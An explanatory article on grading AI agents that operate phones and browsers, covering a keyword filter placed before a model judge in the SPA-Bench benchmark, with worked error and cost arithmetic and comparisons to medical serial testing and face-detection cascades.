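# Two-Stage Grading of AI Agent Runs: Matching Key Elements Before Calling a Model Judge

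## Agent runs and the three ways to grade them

Two-stage grading is a method for deciding whether an AI agent completed a task. The first stage runs a check that takes little compute on every attempt, such as looking for certain words on the screen. The second stage uses an AI model, which takes more compute, to examine only the attempts that pass. The agents operate phones, web browsers and desktop computers through the same screens that people use. At each step, a large language model receives the current screen and outputs an action, such as a tap or some text to type. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or reaches the step limit.

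*LLM-Powered GUI Agents in Phone Automation* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier automation scripts, which replayed a fixed sequence of actions and tended to fail when an app changed its layout or a pop-up appeared. An agent can often work around such changes. But a tester then can't know in advance which screens the agent will pass through, so a check written for one sequence of screens is of little use.

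Developers grade each attempt partly to compare agents. They run the agents on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks scored by a common method, and the main result is usually the share of tasks completed. They also use the grades in training. In reinforcement learning, the grade becomes the reward that makes a model more likely to repeat what it did. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that agents in general are hard to grade because they act over many turns, change the state of the system they work in, and adapt to what they find.

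### One task, from instruction to last screenshot

*SPA-Bench* (Chen, Yuen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for smartphone agents, includes the task "Get the search results for gaming headset" in the shopping app Temu. A person needs three steps. The benchmark allows an agent twice as many steps as a person needs, so the limit for this task is six.

In one possible successful attempt, the agent receives the instruction and a screenshot of the phone's home screen, and taps the Temu icon. The app opens with a promotional offer covering the page, so the agent taps the cross in the offer's corner. It then taps the search bar, types the two words and presses the search key. A page of headsets loads, with the words still in the search bar, and the agent stops after five actions.

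A run is the full record of an agent's attempt at one task (many papers say "trajectory"). In SPA-Bench, it consists of screenshots, actions and logs. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) store the screenshot, the action and the agent's written reasoning for every step, along with the UI tree, a structured list of the buttons, labels and text fields on the screen. The Temu run is short. Of the 931 phone runs they collected, about 62% had more than eight screenshots, and 12 had more than 48.

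Runs on websites have the same structure, but many end with an answer as well as a final screen, because the user asked a question. *EVIDENT* (2026), a benchmark for web agents, therefore grades the final answer separately and checks whether each claim in it can be traced to something on the pages the agent visited. A plausible price that appeared on none of those pages does not count as a good answer, even if the run looks complete.

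### People, rules and model judges

Anthropic divides graders into human, code-based and model-based ones, and the division fits phone and browser runs well.

Human grading is the most direct method. Wang and colleagues recruited nine graduate students to grade their collection, with two to four students assigned to each run. The students could replay the screenshots as a video, view the screens before and after each action, and read the agent's reasoning. When their verdicts differed, they discussed the run and agreed on one. Because a person has to review every run, the work grows in proportion to the number of runs, and human grading isn't feasible for training. In Wang and colleagues' training experiment, each step produced 16 new runs and training lasted up to 300 steps, so a single model could require 4,800 verdicts. People also overlook details in long runs, and two careful graders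 can read a vague instruction differently. Researchers still usually judge other grading methods against human verdicts because they have no better standard.

A fixed rule is code that grades a run without using any model. Some rules inspect the device itself, such as the scripts in the AndroidWorld benchmark that check the phone's state after the run. Other rules compare the run with key elements, which are items a person stored beforehand, such as a word that must appear, a button that must be switched on, or a screen the agent must reach. For the Temu task, the key elements are the words "gaming" and "headset".

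Rules take almost no computation to run, but writing them takes work. Wang and colleagues point out that each task needs its own engineering, which does not carry over easily to new apps. Rules that inspect the device also need access to it. In their test environment, the AndroidWorld tasks ran on a version of Android that gave software full access to the system but had no Google Play Store, while the tasks from other benchmarks ran with the store but without that access. A tester grading runs in a commercial shopping app will often have little to go on except what appears on the screen. Rules also make errors in cases their writer did not foresee. A strict rule rejects a success that took an unexpected form, and a loose one accepts a failure because the right words appeared for an unrelated reason.

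The remaining option is a judge, a language model that can usually read images. It receives the instruction and some or all of the run, then returns a verdict of success or failure. One general prompt can serve for headsets, calendars and flight searches, so no one has to prepare anything for each task. However, judging each run takes time and money, and more screenshots mean a larger bill. Judges may accept failed runs because a screen resembles the goal or because they overlook a condition in the instruction. They also reject good runs for lacking a confirmation that the task never required.

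### Why the last screen can mislead

Some automatic graders look only at the last screenshot, which is much simpler and often works for the Temu task. This method is harder to use more generally because people ask agents to do many different things, and because of how apps and agents tend to behave.

Most tasks have several valid solutions. An agent can type "gaming headset" into the search bar or tap a suggestion that the app offers after the first few letters. A grader that compares the agent's actions with a recorded human demonstration will wrongly reject whichever one the human didn't use. Grading the outcome instead of the actions removes that problem, but outcomes vary too. One agent may stop at the top of the results while another scrolls down until the search bar is out of view. Some tasks even require no action, because the goal is already met when the agent first looks. In this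 case, the judge prompt in *OS-Themis* (2026), a framework that produces rewards for training screen-operating agents, allows a verdict of success if the agent explicitly recognized that nothing remained to be done.

The last screenshot of a run does not always show whether the agent succeeded. Wang and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to add a list of songs to a music player's queue. It succeeded, but it used a menu that closed afterward and never opened the queue itself, so no screenshot showed the result. In another run, the agent had to create a note with a given file name and text in a note-taking app. Both were visible in the editor, but the agent had not saved the note, so the file did not exist.

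The judge in *AJ-Bench* (2026) can operate the desktop computer after the agent has finished. Its prompt requires it to explore other sheets and tabs before giving a verdict, because the object in question may not be in the one first visible. This is an improvement on judging from a fixed image, but it is only possible while the environment is still running.

A promotional pop-up can cover the results that the agent was asked to find, and a banner for gaming headsets on Temu's front page would put both required words on the screen before the agent had searched for anything. Chen and colleagues also warn their judge model that screenshots sometimes miss a pop-up. A tap that closed one can then look pointless in the record.

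Finally, agents do not always stop when they are done. In another run from Wang and colleagues, the task was to create a subfolder in the phone's picture directory. The agent created it and then moved to a different location. The last screenshot showed only that location, and judges that relied on it called the run a failure. The obvious remedy is to give credit for success in the middle of a run, as the judge guidelines in SPA-Bench do. The grader must then also check that nothing the agent did later reversed the result.

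Graders can disagree about how far this credit should extend. *AJ-Bench* tells its judge to go by the final state of the computer and disregard errors along the way. That is sensible for a task that leaves something behind, such as an edited spreadsheet, but the Temu task leaves only a page of results. If the agent finds the page and then opens one of the headsets, a grader who looks for the page at the end will fail the run, while one who credits success in the middle will pass it. Both have read the screenshots correctly but disagree about what the instruction asked for, so the benchmark's designer has to decide. A similar disagreement arose over the task "Start chatting in message", where the human labeler accepted opening a new conversation and the judges required a sent message.

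An accurate screenshot may also not be enough to show that a run succeeded. One task in the same collection was to find one-way flights from Hong Kong to London on a certain date and say which was cheapest. Judges accepted a run because its last screen showed the right route, date and cabin class, but the agent had failed the task because it never identified the cheapest flight.

### Counting the errors

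To compare graders one needs a common way of counting their mistakes. Wang and colleagues treat a successful run as the "positive" case, which is the usual convention. A false acceptance is then a failed run that the grader marks as a success, and a false rejection is a successful run that it marks as a failure. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a grader goes through 100 runs, of which 40 really succeeded:

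| | Graded as success | Graded as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Really succeeded (40) | 36 correct acceptances | 4 false rejections |
| Really failed (60) | 6 false acceptances | 54 correct rejections |

Precision is the share of runs graded as successes that really succeeded. Here it is 36 / (36 + 6), or about 86%. Recall is the share of truly successful runs that the grader recognized, 36 / (36 + 4), or 90%. False acceptances lower precision, and false rejections lower recall. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean:

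F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which comes to about 88% in this example. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two figures, and this is the point of using it. A useless grader that accepted all 100 runs would have a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%. Their ordinary average is a respectable 70%, whereas F1 is 57%.

A grader's precision depends on how good the agent is as well as on the grader itself. The grader in the table accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures. If a weaker agent succeeds in only 10 of 100 runs, the same grader will accept 9 successes and 9 failures, so its precision drops to 50% even though its recall and its rate of accepting failures are unchanged. The success rate that a benchmark reports can also hide grading errors. The grader in the table misjudged ten runs, but most of the mistakes cancelled out, so it accepted 42 runs when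 the true number of successes was 40. That may be tolerable when ranking agents, but it isn't in training, because each false acceptance rewards the model for a failure and a false rejection elsewhere does nothing to correct that.

### Putting a rule before the judge

Two-stage grading, also known as coarse-to-fine grading, combines a fixed rule with a model judge, and SPA-Bench applies it to phone runs. The rule acts as a filter that marks a run as a failure if the task's key elements are missing and otherwise passes it to the judge, whose verdict is final. In the Temu task, if the agent got stuck on a page with neither "gaming" nor "headset" on it, the filter rejects the run and the tester doesn't pay for a model call. If the agent typed both words but never pressed the search key, the run passes the filter because the words are on the screen, and the judge has to detect that no results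 loaded. This design relies on a missing word usually being a stronger sign of failure than a present word is of success. Its weakness is that the judge can't correct the filter when it wrongly rejects a successful run, because the judge never receives that run.

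## What a filter saves and which errors it changes

Each rejection by the filter saves the price of a judge call, but it also settles the verdict. Three shares determine how often this happens. Let s be the share of runs that really succeed, a the share of successes that the filter passes on, and b the share of failures that it passes on. In a good filter, a is close to 1 and b is close to 0. The pass rate q, which is the share of all runs that reach the judge, is

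q = s·a + (1 − s)·b

and the average cost of grading a run is

cost per run = filter cost + q × judge cost + (annotation cost per task / runs per task)

The last term is the cost of writing down the key elements. This is done once per task, so its cost per run falls as the same task is run more times. Grading with only a model judge takes one call per run, and grading with only people takes one human verdict per run. Running the filter usually costs so little compared with a call to a large model that a rough calculation can leave it out.

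### Why recall cannot rise

A two-stage grader accepts a run only if both the filter and the judge accept it. If the judge's verdicts don't depend on the filter, the runs accepted by both stages are a subset of those the judge would accept alone. Adding the filter therefore can't increase the number of correct or false acceptances. Recall falls if the filter removes any correct acceptances. Precision usually rises, but it falls if the filter removes a larger proportion of correct acceptances than of false ones.

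The filter also limits recall. If it passes 98% of successes, recall can't exceed 98%, however good the judge is. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes the same limit for medical tests done in sequence. If the first test misses a patient, doctors never run the second, so its accuracy doesn't help. A filter in front of a perfect judge would still save money, but it could only make the grades worse, because there would be no false acceptances to remove. As judges improve, the case for a filter depends more on cost and less on accuracy.

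Suppose the judge accepts a share r of the successes and a share f of the failures. If the two stages make their errors independently, together they accept a share a·r of the successes and b·f of the failures. Independence here means that among successes, and separately among failures, the filter's verdict does not help predict the judge's.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 runs, 400 succeeded. The filter passes 98% of the successes and 40% of the failures. Of the runs that pass the filter, the judge accepts 95% of the successes and 15% of the failures.

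On its own, the judge accepts 380 successes and 90 failures. With the filter in front, 392 successes and 240 failures reach the judge, which reduces the number of calls from 1,000 to 632, a saving of 36.8%. If the errors are independent, the judge accepts 95% of the 392 successes and 15% of the 240 failures. The last row of the table changes one assumption, as discussed below under shared mistakes.

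| | Judge calls | Correct acceptances | False acceptances | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 1,000 | 380 | 90 | 80.9% | 95.0% | 0.874 |
| Filter and judge, independent errors | 632 | 372.4 | 36 | 91.2% | 93.1% | 0.921 |
| Filter and judge, all 90 false acceptances pass the filter | 632 | 372.4 | 90 | 80.5% | 93.1% | 0.864 |

With independent errors, the filter costs 7.6 correct acceptances and removes 54 false ones. Whether such an exchange raises F1 follows from its definition, which one can rewrite as

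F1 = 2 × correct acceptances / (correct acceptances + false acceptances + true successes)

Comparing this fraction before and after filtering shows that the filter raises F1 if it removes more than 2/F1 − 1 false acceptances for each correct one it loses, where F1 is the score of the judge alone. For a judge at 0.874 the figure is about 1.3, so this filter had to remove about ten false acceptances to break even. F1 weights the two kinds of error almost equally, but someone who uses the grades as rewards in training may care far more about the 54 rewarded failures than about the lost successes.

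### The same arithmetic in medicine and computer vision

Public health services call this arrangement serial testing. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* explains that in HIV testing, a highly sensitive test usually comes first, and only people who test positive take a highly specific second test, which can then be more expensive. In *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, Pokharel, White and colleagues (2022) simulated a COVID-19 version in which a rapid antigen test came before PCR, a slower laboratory method. They assumed that the rapid test detects 70% of infections and wrongly flags 3% of uninfected people, compared with 90% and 2% for PCR. Among 100,000 people with 20,000 infections, 16,400 go on to PCR, as the formula for q gives (0.2 × 0.70 + 0.8 × 0.03 = 0.164). False positives fall from 1,600 with PCR alone to 48, but missed infections rise from 2,000 to 7,400. The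 sequence detects 63% of infections, fewer than either test alone. When only 50 people in 100,000 are infected, the number of PCR tests drops to 3,034. The order of the tests doesn't affect the sequence's accuracy, so putting the rapid test first only saves money and time. Pokharel and colleagues also simulated the opposite rule, with PCR only for people who test negative. It finds 97% of infections but saves few PCR tests and produces more false positives than PCR alone.

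In computer vision, the corresponding design is the detector cascade. Viola and Jones (2004), in *Robust Real-Time Face Detection*, built a detector that examines small windows of an image, at many positions and sizes, with up to 38 classifiers in a row. Any classifier can permanently discard a window. The first computes only two simple brightness features, but it discards about half of the windows without a face and keeps close to 100% of those with one. In a smaller experiment, a cascade of ten small classifiers was about as accurate as one large classifier and nearly ten times faster. The savings are this large because faces are rare. *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, also by Viola and Jones, reports that at most a few dozen of some 50,000 windows contain a face, and that on average fewer than two of the 38 stages ran per window. Designers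 can also lower the threshold of an early stage until it misses almost no faces. *Training Effective Node Classifiers for Cascade Classification* (2013) gives a 99.7% detection rate with 50% false positives as an example target for each stage. A list of required words has no such threshold, though its writer can make it more lenient by leaving words out.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

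The F1 of 0.921 in the worked example depends on the judge catching the same share of the failures that pass the filter as it does of all failures. If all 90 of the judge's false acceptances are instead among the 240 failures that pass, the judge would have caught the 360 rejected failures anyway, so the filter prevents no false acceptances. It still saves 36.8% of the calls and loses eight successes, and F1 drops to 0.864, slightly below the judge alone.

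In this scenario the judge still accepts 15% of all failures, but that is 37.5% of the failures that reach it. Viola and Jones observed the same effect in their cascade, where the windows that passed the first stage were harder than typical ones and later classifiers produced more false positives at the same detection rate. They multiplied the stages' error rates to get the overall rate, but they defined each stage's rate on the examples that reach it, so the formula holds even when errors are correlated. A tester who measures the filter and the judge separately on all runs and then multiplies must assume that their errors are independent. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical researchers commonly make this assumption because it simplifies the mathematics and because manufacturers typically don't report how their tests depend on one another.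 Measuring the judge on runs that have passed the filter makes the assumption unnecessary.

The algebra for dependent tests adds one term to each product. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease in sheep, uses this form, and in the notation for runs it becomes

share of successes accepted = a·r + covariance among successes

share of failures accepted = b·f + covariance among failures

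In the worked example, b·f is 0.06. When all 90 false acceptances pass the filter, the share of failures accepted is 0.15, so the covariance is 0.09, the largest value these rates allow. Covariance among successes has the opposite effect. If the filter loses successes that the judge would have rejected anyway, recall falls by less than the independent calculation predicts. A filter that closely resembles the judge therefore lowers recall only slightly, but it also barely improves precision.

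When both stages look at the same screen, their errors are likely to be correlated. A run that never left the phone's home screen lacks the required words, so the filter rejects it, and almost any judge would too. The Temu run that stopped before the search started is harder to catch, because the typed words that get it past the filter could also make a careless judge think the search had finished. *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) describes a similar failure on a desktop computer. The user wanted Chrome to warn about unsafe websites, and the agent found the right group of settings but chose the wrong level of protection. A judge model accepted the run, and a filter that searched the screen for the setting's name would probably have passed it too.

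Some information doesn't appear on the screen. In *Interactive Reward Agent*, the judge saw the desktop before and after the run but had no access to files, configuration or the internal state of applications. *WindowsWorld* (2026), a benchmark of tasks across several desktop applications, compared a judge model with two human annotators on 518 intermediate checkpoints. Agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The remaining disagreements came mainly from information missing from the screenshots. The judge wrongly accepted some checkpoints because a change of windows had covered the program's real state, and wrongly rejected others because the agent had minimized the window after reaching the right state. Software that reads text from the same screenshots would also lack this hidden information.

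How strongly the errors of a word filter and a judge model are correlated has to be measured, but other tests show how wrong it can be to assume independence. Fanshawe and colleagues analyzed patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice. Of the 1,299 who had no cancer, 129 tested positive the first time and 111 the second. If the errors were independent, about 11 people would have tested positive both times, but 63 did. Repeating the same test is an extreme case, since whatever triggers a false positive may still be present the second time.

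Different models also tend to make errors on the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared the labels with the majority view of 100 people. On the main dataset, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.39, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Suppose the errors of the filter and judge in the worked example had a correlation of 0.39 on failed runs and none on successful ones. The two stages would then make 77 false acceptances and have an F1 of 0.877, hardly better than the judge alone. In the case where all 90 false acceptances pass the filter, the correlation is about 0.51. The 0.39 is only an illustration,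 because Kohli tested language models reading text, and a program that matches words works quite differently. Still, a moderate correlation is enough to cancel almost all of the gain in accuracy, while the saving in calls stays the same.

A check that uses other evidence, such as whether the file exists on the device, should share fewer of the judge's mistakes. Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, found a comparable pattern in systems that answer questions with a cheap model and pass the uncertain ones to a costlier one. Two-model sequences raised accuracy by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points over the best single model at the same budget, but allowing a third model rarely helped. In simulations, a third model helped on four of five benchmarks when the confidence scores were highly accurate and reflected only the current model's mistakes. The benefit disappeared when the scores also reflected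 difficulty that all the models shared.

### Better agents leave less to save

The share of judge calls that a filter saves is 1 − q. Rearranging the formula for q gives

saving = (1 − b) − s·(a − b)

which falls in a straight line as the agent's success rate rises. Even a perfect filter could save only 1 − s, since every success has to reach the judge. With the filter from the worked example, the saving is 54.2% if 10% of runs succeed and 36.8% if 40% do.

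Suppose a stronger agent succeeds in 900 of 1,000 runs. The filter passes 882 successes and 40 of the 100 failures, so the judge still has to grade 922 runs, a saving of 7.8%. The filter also rejects 18 successes before the judge sees them, so almost a quarter of its 78 rejections are mistakes, compared with 8 of 368 in the original batch. If the filter's and judge's errors are independent, the filter removes nine false acceptances but also about 17 correct ones, and F1 falls from 0.966 to 0.961. With this filter and judge, filtering lowers F1 once the success rate exceeds about 81%, even if their errors are uncorrelated.

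The number of judge calls a filter saves on one group of agents is therefore a poor guide to how many it will save on another. An agent's success rate should rise during training, so a filter that saves many calls early on will save fewer later. The filter could offset this by rejecting a larger share of failures, but a stronger agent's failures may be harder to detect because the agent gets further into the task before going wrong.

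### How many runs repay the annotation

Writing down key elements pays for itself once the saved judge calls are worth more than the annotation. If the filter itself costs nothing to run,

runs per task needed = annotation cost per task / ((1 − q) × judge cost)

If annotating a task costs 1 dollar and a judge call costs 1 cent, a saving of 36.8% comes to 0.368 cents per run on average, so the annotation pays for itself after about 270 runs of the same task. At the stronger agent's 7.8% saving, it takes about 1,280 runs. At the same prices, the reductions that Chen and colleagues measured in SPA-Bench would require about 320 runs for English single-app tasks (31.3%) and about 150 for Chinese ones (67.0%).

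Whether the filter saves money depends on how the runs are spread over tasks. If all 1,000 runs in the worked example are attempts at one task, the judge alone costs 10 dollars and the two stages cost 7.32 dollars, including annotation. If they are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, the judge alone still costs 10 dollars, but the two stages cost 106.32 dollars. Human grading alone, at an assumed one dollar per verdict, would cost 1,000 dollars in both cases.

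A benchmark seldom has enough runs per task to recover the cost of annotation. SPA-Bench covers 11 agents, so one attempt by each gives 11 runs of a task. Training produces far more, but at these prices even the savings on the 4,800 verdicts in the training experiment described earlier would cover the annotation of only about 17 tasks. The number of runs needed depends heavily on the price of a judge call. At 10 cents per call, which is more plausible for long runs with many screenshots, 27 runs per task are enough. When the second stage is a person who costs a dollar per verdict, the annotation pays for itself on the third run. As model prices fall, more runs are needed because the cost of human annotation stays the same. A tester with few runs per task could still use a filter to improve precision, but the annotation would cost more than the filter saves.

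### How a filter can change a ranking

A filter can change how agents rank, because agents reach the same goal in different ways and the filter may reject a larger share of one agent's successes than another's. If it rejected the same share of every agent's successes, all scores would drop but the agents' order would normally stay the same. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an audit of the scripts that grade OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop tasks. The auditors found no false acceptances. In the runs of one agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, one annotator found 37 false rejections and another found 35, with 34 in common. In one case the agent had typed shell commands instead of using the graphical interface. In another it had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the script checked only column C. A filter that looks for words on the screen could reject even more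 successes by an agent that uses shell commands than these scripts do, because that agent may never open the screen where the words would appear.

Suppose agent X succeeds in 50% of its runs and agent Y in 48%. With the judge from the worked example grading alone, the measured success rates would be 55.0% for X and 53.4% for Y, which are both too high but in the right order. Now suppose a filter runs before the judge and passes 40% of both agents' failures and 98% of Y's successes, but only 88% of X's successes, because X often takes routes that the annotator didn't foresee. If the filter's and judge's errors are independent, the measured rates become 44.8% for X and 47.8% for Y, so the weaker agent ranks higher. The order flips once the filter passes fewer than about 94% of X's successes.

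There is a standard way to correct a reported success rate for a grader's errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) presents it as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. If R is the share of successes that a grader accepts and F the share of failures that it accepts, then

reported rate = R × true rate + F × (1 − true rate)

true rate = (reported rate − F) / (R − F)

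Both rates come from a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains. The same method works for a filter and judge treated as a single grader. In the worked example with independent errors, R is 0.931 and F is 0.06. The correction recovers agent Y's true 48%, but it gives agent X 44.5% instead of 50% because the two stages pass only 83.6% of X's successes. Using the same R and F for every agent can't repair the ranking, since the formula then shifts and scales all the scores in the same way, which keeps their order.

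*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls the condition for reusing error rates across models "judge invariance". A filter that favors one agent's habits violates this condition. The paper also warns that the correction becomes unstable when R and F are close together. To compare X and Y fairly, a tester would have to estimate R and F separately for each agent, using human-graded samples that include runs the filter rejected.

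## SPA-Bench: how required words are matched on screen

Whether a word filter passes nearly every successful run depends on which words the annotator chose and how the program looks for them. Chen and colleagues published the matching procedure, example words and judge's prompt for SPA-Bench, the benchmark with the Temu task. The team, from Huawei Noah's Ark Lab and three universities, presented the benchmark at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference.

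SPA-Bench has 340 Android tasks, half in English and half in Chinese. Of these, 300 take place in a single app and 40 require switching between apps. The benchmark includes 11 agents, of which seven use OpenAI's GPT-4o and four use models that their developers fine-tuned for operating screens.

Earlier phone benchmarks mostly covered system apps and Google's own apps in English, where ads and pop-ups are rare. Their automatic graders often needed validation code for each task, or relied on Android's View Hierarchy, a structured description of the screen that is unavailable in some apps that display web content. Chen and colleagues wanted to include commercial apps, some of which restrict logins or don't work on emulated phones, so they ran most of the Chinese tasks, and some English ones in WhatsApp and OneNote, on physical devices. A grader that needs only screenshots and a log of actions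 can work in all these settings. To limit human labor and model calls, the team had the grader search for required words before calling the model.

### How annotators choose the words

For each single-app task, an annotator performs the task by hand and records screenshots, with exactly one action between consecutive screenshots. The annotator avoids irrelevant actions, as well as shortcuts that depend on recommendations or the user's history. The annotator then writes down the key components, which are words or phrases that should appear in the last screenshot of any successful run. Chen and colleagues consider only the final state because different correct routes usually lead to the same one.

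The tasks come in sets of increasing difficulty. A person generally needs fewer than five actions at Level 1, fewer than ten at Level 2 and fewer than fifteen at Level 3. In the food delivery app Deliveroo, the Level 1 task is to get the search results for McDonald's, and its only key component is "mcdonald". At Level 2, the agent has to enter a McDonald's restaurant and search for fries there, and the key component is "fries". At Level 3, the agent has to add one small and two medium fries to the basket and then view the basket, and the key components are "order" and "fries".

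These lists omit most of what the instructions require. The Level 2 list doesn't require the restaurant to be a McDonald's, and the Level 3 list leaves out sizes and quantities. This is reasonable for a filter meant to discard runs unrelated to the task. Adding more words would reject more failed runs, but it could also reject successful runs that don't display those words.

The annotators cross-checked one another's instructions, demonstrations and key components. They also tried the tasks on different devices, Android versions and app versions, and repeated the validation before the experiments. This should catch labels that differ between app versions. But these trials were meant to confirm that the tasks were feasible, which doesn't guarantee that every valid way of finishing a task leaves the key components on the screen.

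The testers restore an emulator's saved state only after an agent has attempted all its tasks, so a folder created in one task is still there during the next. Tasks in the same set therefore use different names for what they create. This also helps the filter, which could otherwise match a required word that was on the screen before the agent had done anything.

Yuen, Chen and colleagues say on the project page that their pipeline "requires no further human effort", which is true for grading more runs of the existing tasks. But someone who adds a single-app task must either write key components for it or skip the filter and pay for a judge call on every run. Listing two words is much quicker than writing a script to inspect an app's data, but it checks much less.

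Cross-app tasks have no key components because their final states vary too much, so the word filter covers only the 300 single-app tasks. The pipeline instead divides cross-app runs into subtasks, each tied to one app.

### From screenshot to match

The filter works through a run as follows:

1. It takes the last screenshot and extracts the text with PaddleOCR, an open-source OCR program.
2. It converts the text to lowercase and joins the pieces together.
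3. It looks for the key components in the joined text.
4. If they match, it passes the run to the judge. Otherwise it moves back one screenshot and starts again.
5. If it reaches the first screenshot without a match, it marks the run as failed, and the judge never receives it.

SPA-Bench lowercases the OCR text and joins it to reduce inaccuracies. OCR programs usually return text in fragments, such as one per line or button, so without joining, a phrase that wraps onto a second line would be split.

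Checking screenshots from last to first saves time but doesn't affect the verdict, because a match on any screenshot is enough. If a successful run ends on the expected screen, the filter reads only one image, but it must read every image of a run that it rejects.

Checking earlier screenshots makes the filter more lenient than the definition of a key component, which refers only to the final screenshot. An agent that reaches the right page and then leaves it can still pass. A longer run also has more opportunities to match by accident. Suppose each screenshot of a failed run had an independent 5% chance of containing the required words for an unrelated reason. A run with seven screenshots, the most that the Temu task allows, would then pass 30% of the time. A Level 3 task that takes a person 14 actions allows the agent 28, and a run with 29 screenshots would pass 77% of the time. Neighboring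 screenshots tend to look alike, so the real increase would be smaller.

Neither Chen and colleagues nor the project page states whether all the components have to appear on the same screenshot. They probably do, since the definition refers to one final screenshot, the pipeline flowchart shows the program processing one screenshot at a time, and all four components in the only worked example are on the last screen. If the program instead collected matches from the whole run, an agent on the Deliveroo Level 3 task could pass by seeing "order" on one page and "fries" on another, without opening the basket.

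It is also unclear whether a component can match inside a longer word. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a whole-word search would need an extra program to divide the text, and the paper mentions none. That suggests a simple search for the characters anywhere in the text. The joining step raises a related question, because the program could join the fragments with or without spaces. The choice affects both kinds of error:

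| Text from the screen | Key component | Whole words only | Inside words, spaces kept | Inside words, spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gaming headsets | headset | No match | Match | Match |
| gaming head set | headset | No match | No match | Match |
| allow notifications | cat | No match | Match | Match |
| music at home | cat | No match | No match | Match |
| 10:42 | 1 | No match | Match | Match |

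The more lenient methods match "headset" to the plural "headsets" and match a word even when the OCR program has split it in two. They also produce false matches, such as finding the word "cat" inside "notifications" or across the space in "music at home".

### What the judge receives

The judge, GPT-4o, receives the task description, the screenshots in order and, in most settings, the agent's actions. The prompt doesn't include the key components, so the judge's verdict doesn't depend on what the filter found. The filter therefore can't increase recall.

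The prompt contains eleven guidelines, and two more when it includes actions. Several concern errors that a word search can't detect. All subtasks must succeed. Similar items count as different, so an iPhone 12 is wrong if the user asked for an iPhone 11. Reposting something doesn't count as liking it. If the task is to filter a list, the agent must use the app's filter function, and adding the criterion to the search query counts as a failure. The judge should look for small visual differences, such as the color that marks a selected tab.

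Under other guidelines, a run can succeed even if it looks untidy. The agent may complete subtasks in any order unless one depends on another, and it may correct its own mistakes. The judge also gives credit for success in the middle of a run, which is consistent with the lenient backward word search. A filter that checked only the last screenshot would reject some runs that the judge should accept.

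The prompt also tells the judge to be "strict and cautious" and not to make assumptions about anything the screenshots don't show. The judge could therefore reject a run whose result never became visible, such as one where the agent added a song to a queue but didn't open the queue. The actions help in such cases. Besides warning about missed pop-ups, the prompt explains that a single tap can complete several subtasks. The judge should consult the actions only when the screenshots don't settle the question.

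Chen and colleagues tested three ways of presenting the agent's actions to the judge. In the simplest, the judge receives only screenshots. In text mode, the prompt also lists the actions separately. In image mode, a white strip attached to each screenshot describes the action that led to the next screenshot. In text and image modes, a red dot can mark where the agent tapped.

They combined each of these with two forms of answer, which gave six settings. In result-only mode, the judge outputs just 1 for success or 0 for failure. In reason-and-result mode, it first writes a brief explanation and then the digit. The form of answer made no significant difference. Including actions improved the judge's decisions but lengthened the input, which sometimes led to hallucinations. For the remaining evaluations, the team used result-only answers with image actions in English and reason-and-result answers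 with text actions in Chinese. With the filter, these settings had F1 scores of 0.926 and 0.884, respectively, against human verdicts.

### A run that passes both stages

The paper illustrates the pipeline with "airbnb_1", a Level 2 task in the accommodation app Airbnb. The agent is M3A, which uses GPT-4o and receives screenshots and Android's accessibility tree, a list of the elements on the screen. M3A tapped six times, typed once and waited once before declaring the task finished.

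PaddleOCR extracted "wembley stadium" and "1 guest" from the final screenshot. All four key components ("wembley", "stadium", "1" and "guest") appeared in that text, so the filter passed the run after reading a single image. GPT-4o then examined the run in result-only mode with image actions and returned 1.

Because "wembley" and "stadium" are separate components, they still match if the app shows them on different lines or in a different order. But the filter doesn't check that they belong together, so a page about accommodation in Wembley that mentions some other stadium would match both. The "1" is even weaker evidence, because if the program searches inside words, it will find that digit in the phone's clock for much of the day. Most of the evidence in this list comes from "wembley", and the judge has to establish the rest.

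### Words that an agent can display without finishing

Many key components come from the instruction, so an agent can put them on the screen by typing them, as in the Temu run that stopped before the search started. The TikTok task whose only component is "cat" has the same problem, and such a short word is also more likely to match by accident. If the program searches inside words, a request for permission to send notifications would match, because "notifications" contains "cat", and the agent could pass by opening the app and stopping there.

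A longer list doesn't always help. One task in the social network X has the components "agent", "post" and "1". X uses "post" as a label throughout the app, and a "1" could come from the clock, a date or a count of likes. Only "agent" is informative, and even that word may be common on a test account. One cross-app task, for example, has the agent send an email to an address that begins with "agent.benchmark". If the X account has a similar name, its profile page could contain all three components before the agent does anything.

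Data left on an app's servers can also cause false matches, because restoring an emulator doesn't delete it. The testers therefore have to clean up by hand after each cycle, for example by unsubscribing from channels. If they missed a post that one agent had published on X, the next agent could pass the filter by opening a page that showed it. The judge might also wrongly pass that agent, unless it detected that the agent had never written a post.

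Sometimes the required words appear on screen before the agent reaches the goal. In Chen and colleagues' flowchart example, the agent has to open the notification settings and turn on Notification History, and the components are "notification" and "history". On many Android phones, the notification settings include an entry with exactly that name, so an agent that stops there will pass without having turned anything on. Adding more words wouldn't solve this, because success depends on the position of a switch, which OCR doesn't read. LlamaTouch, another phone benchmark, can match the state of screen elements as well as their text.

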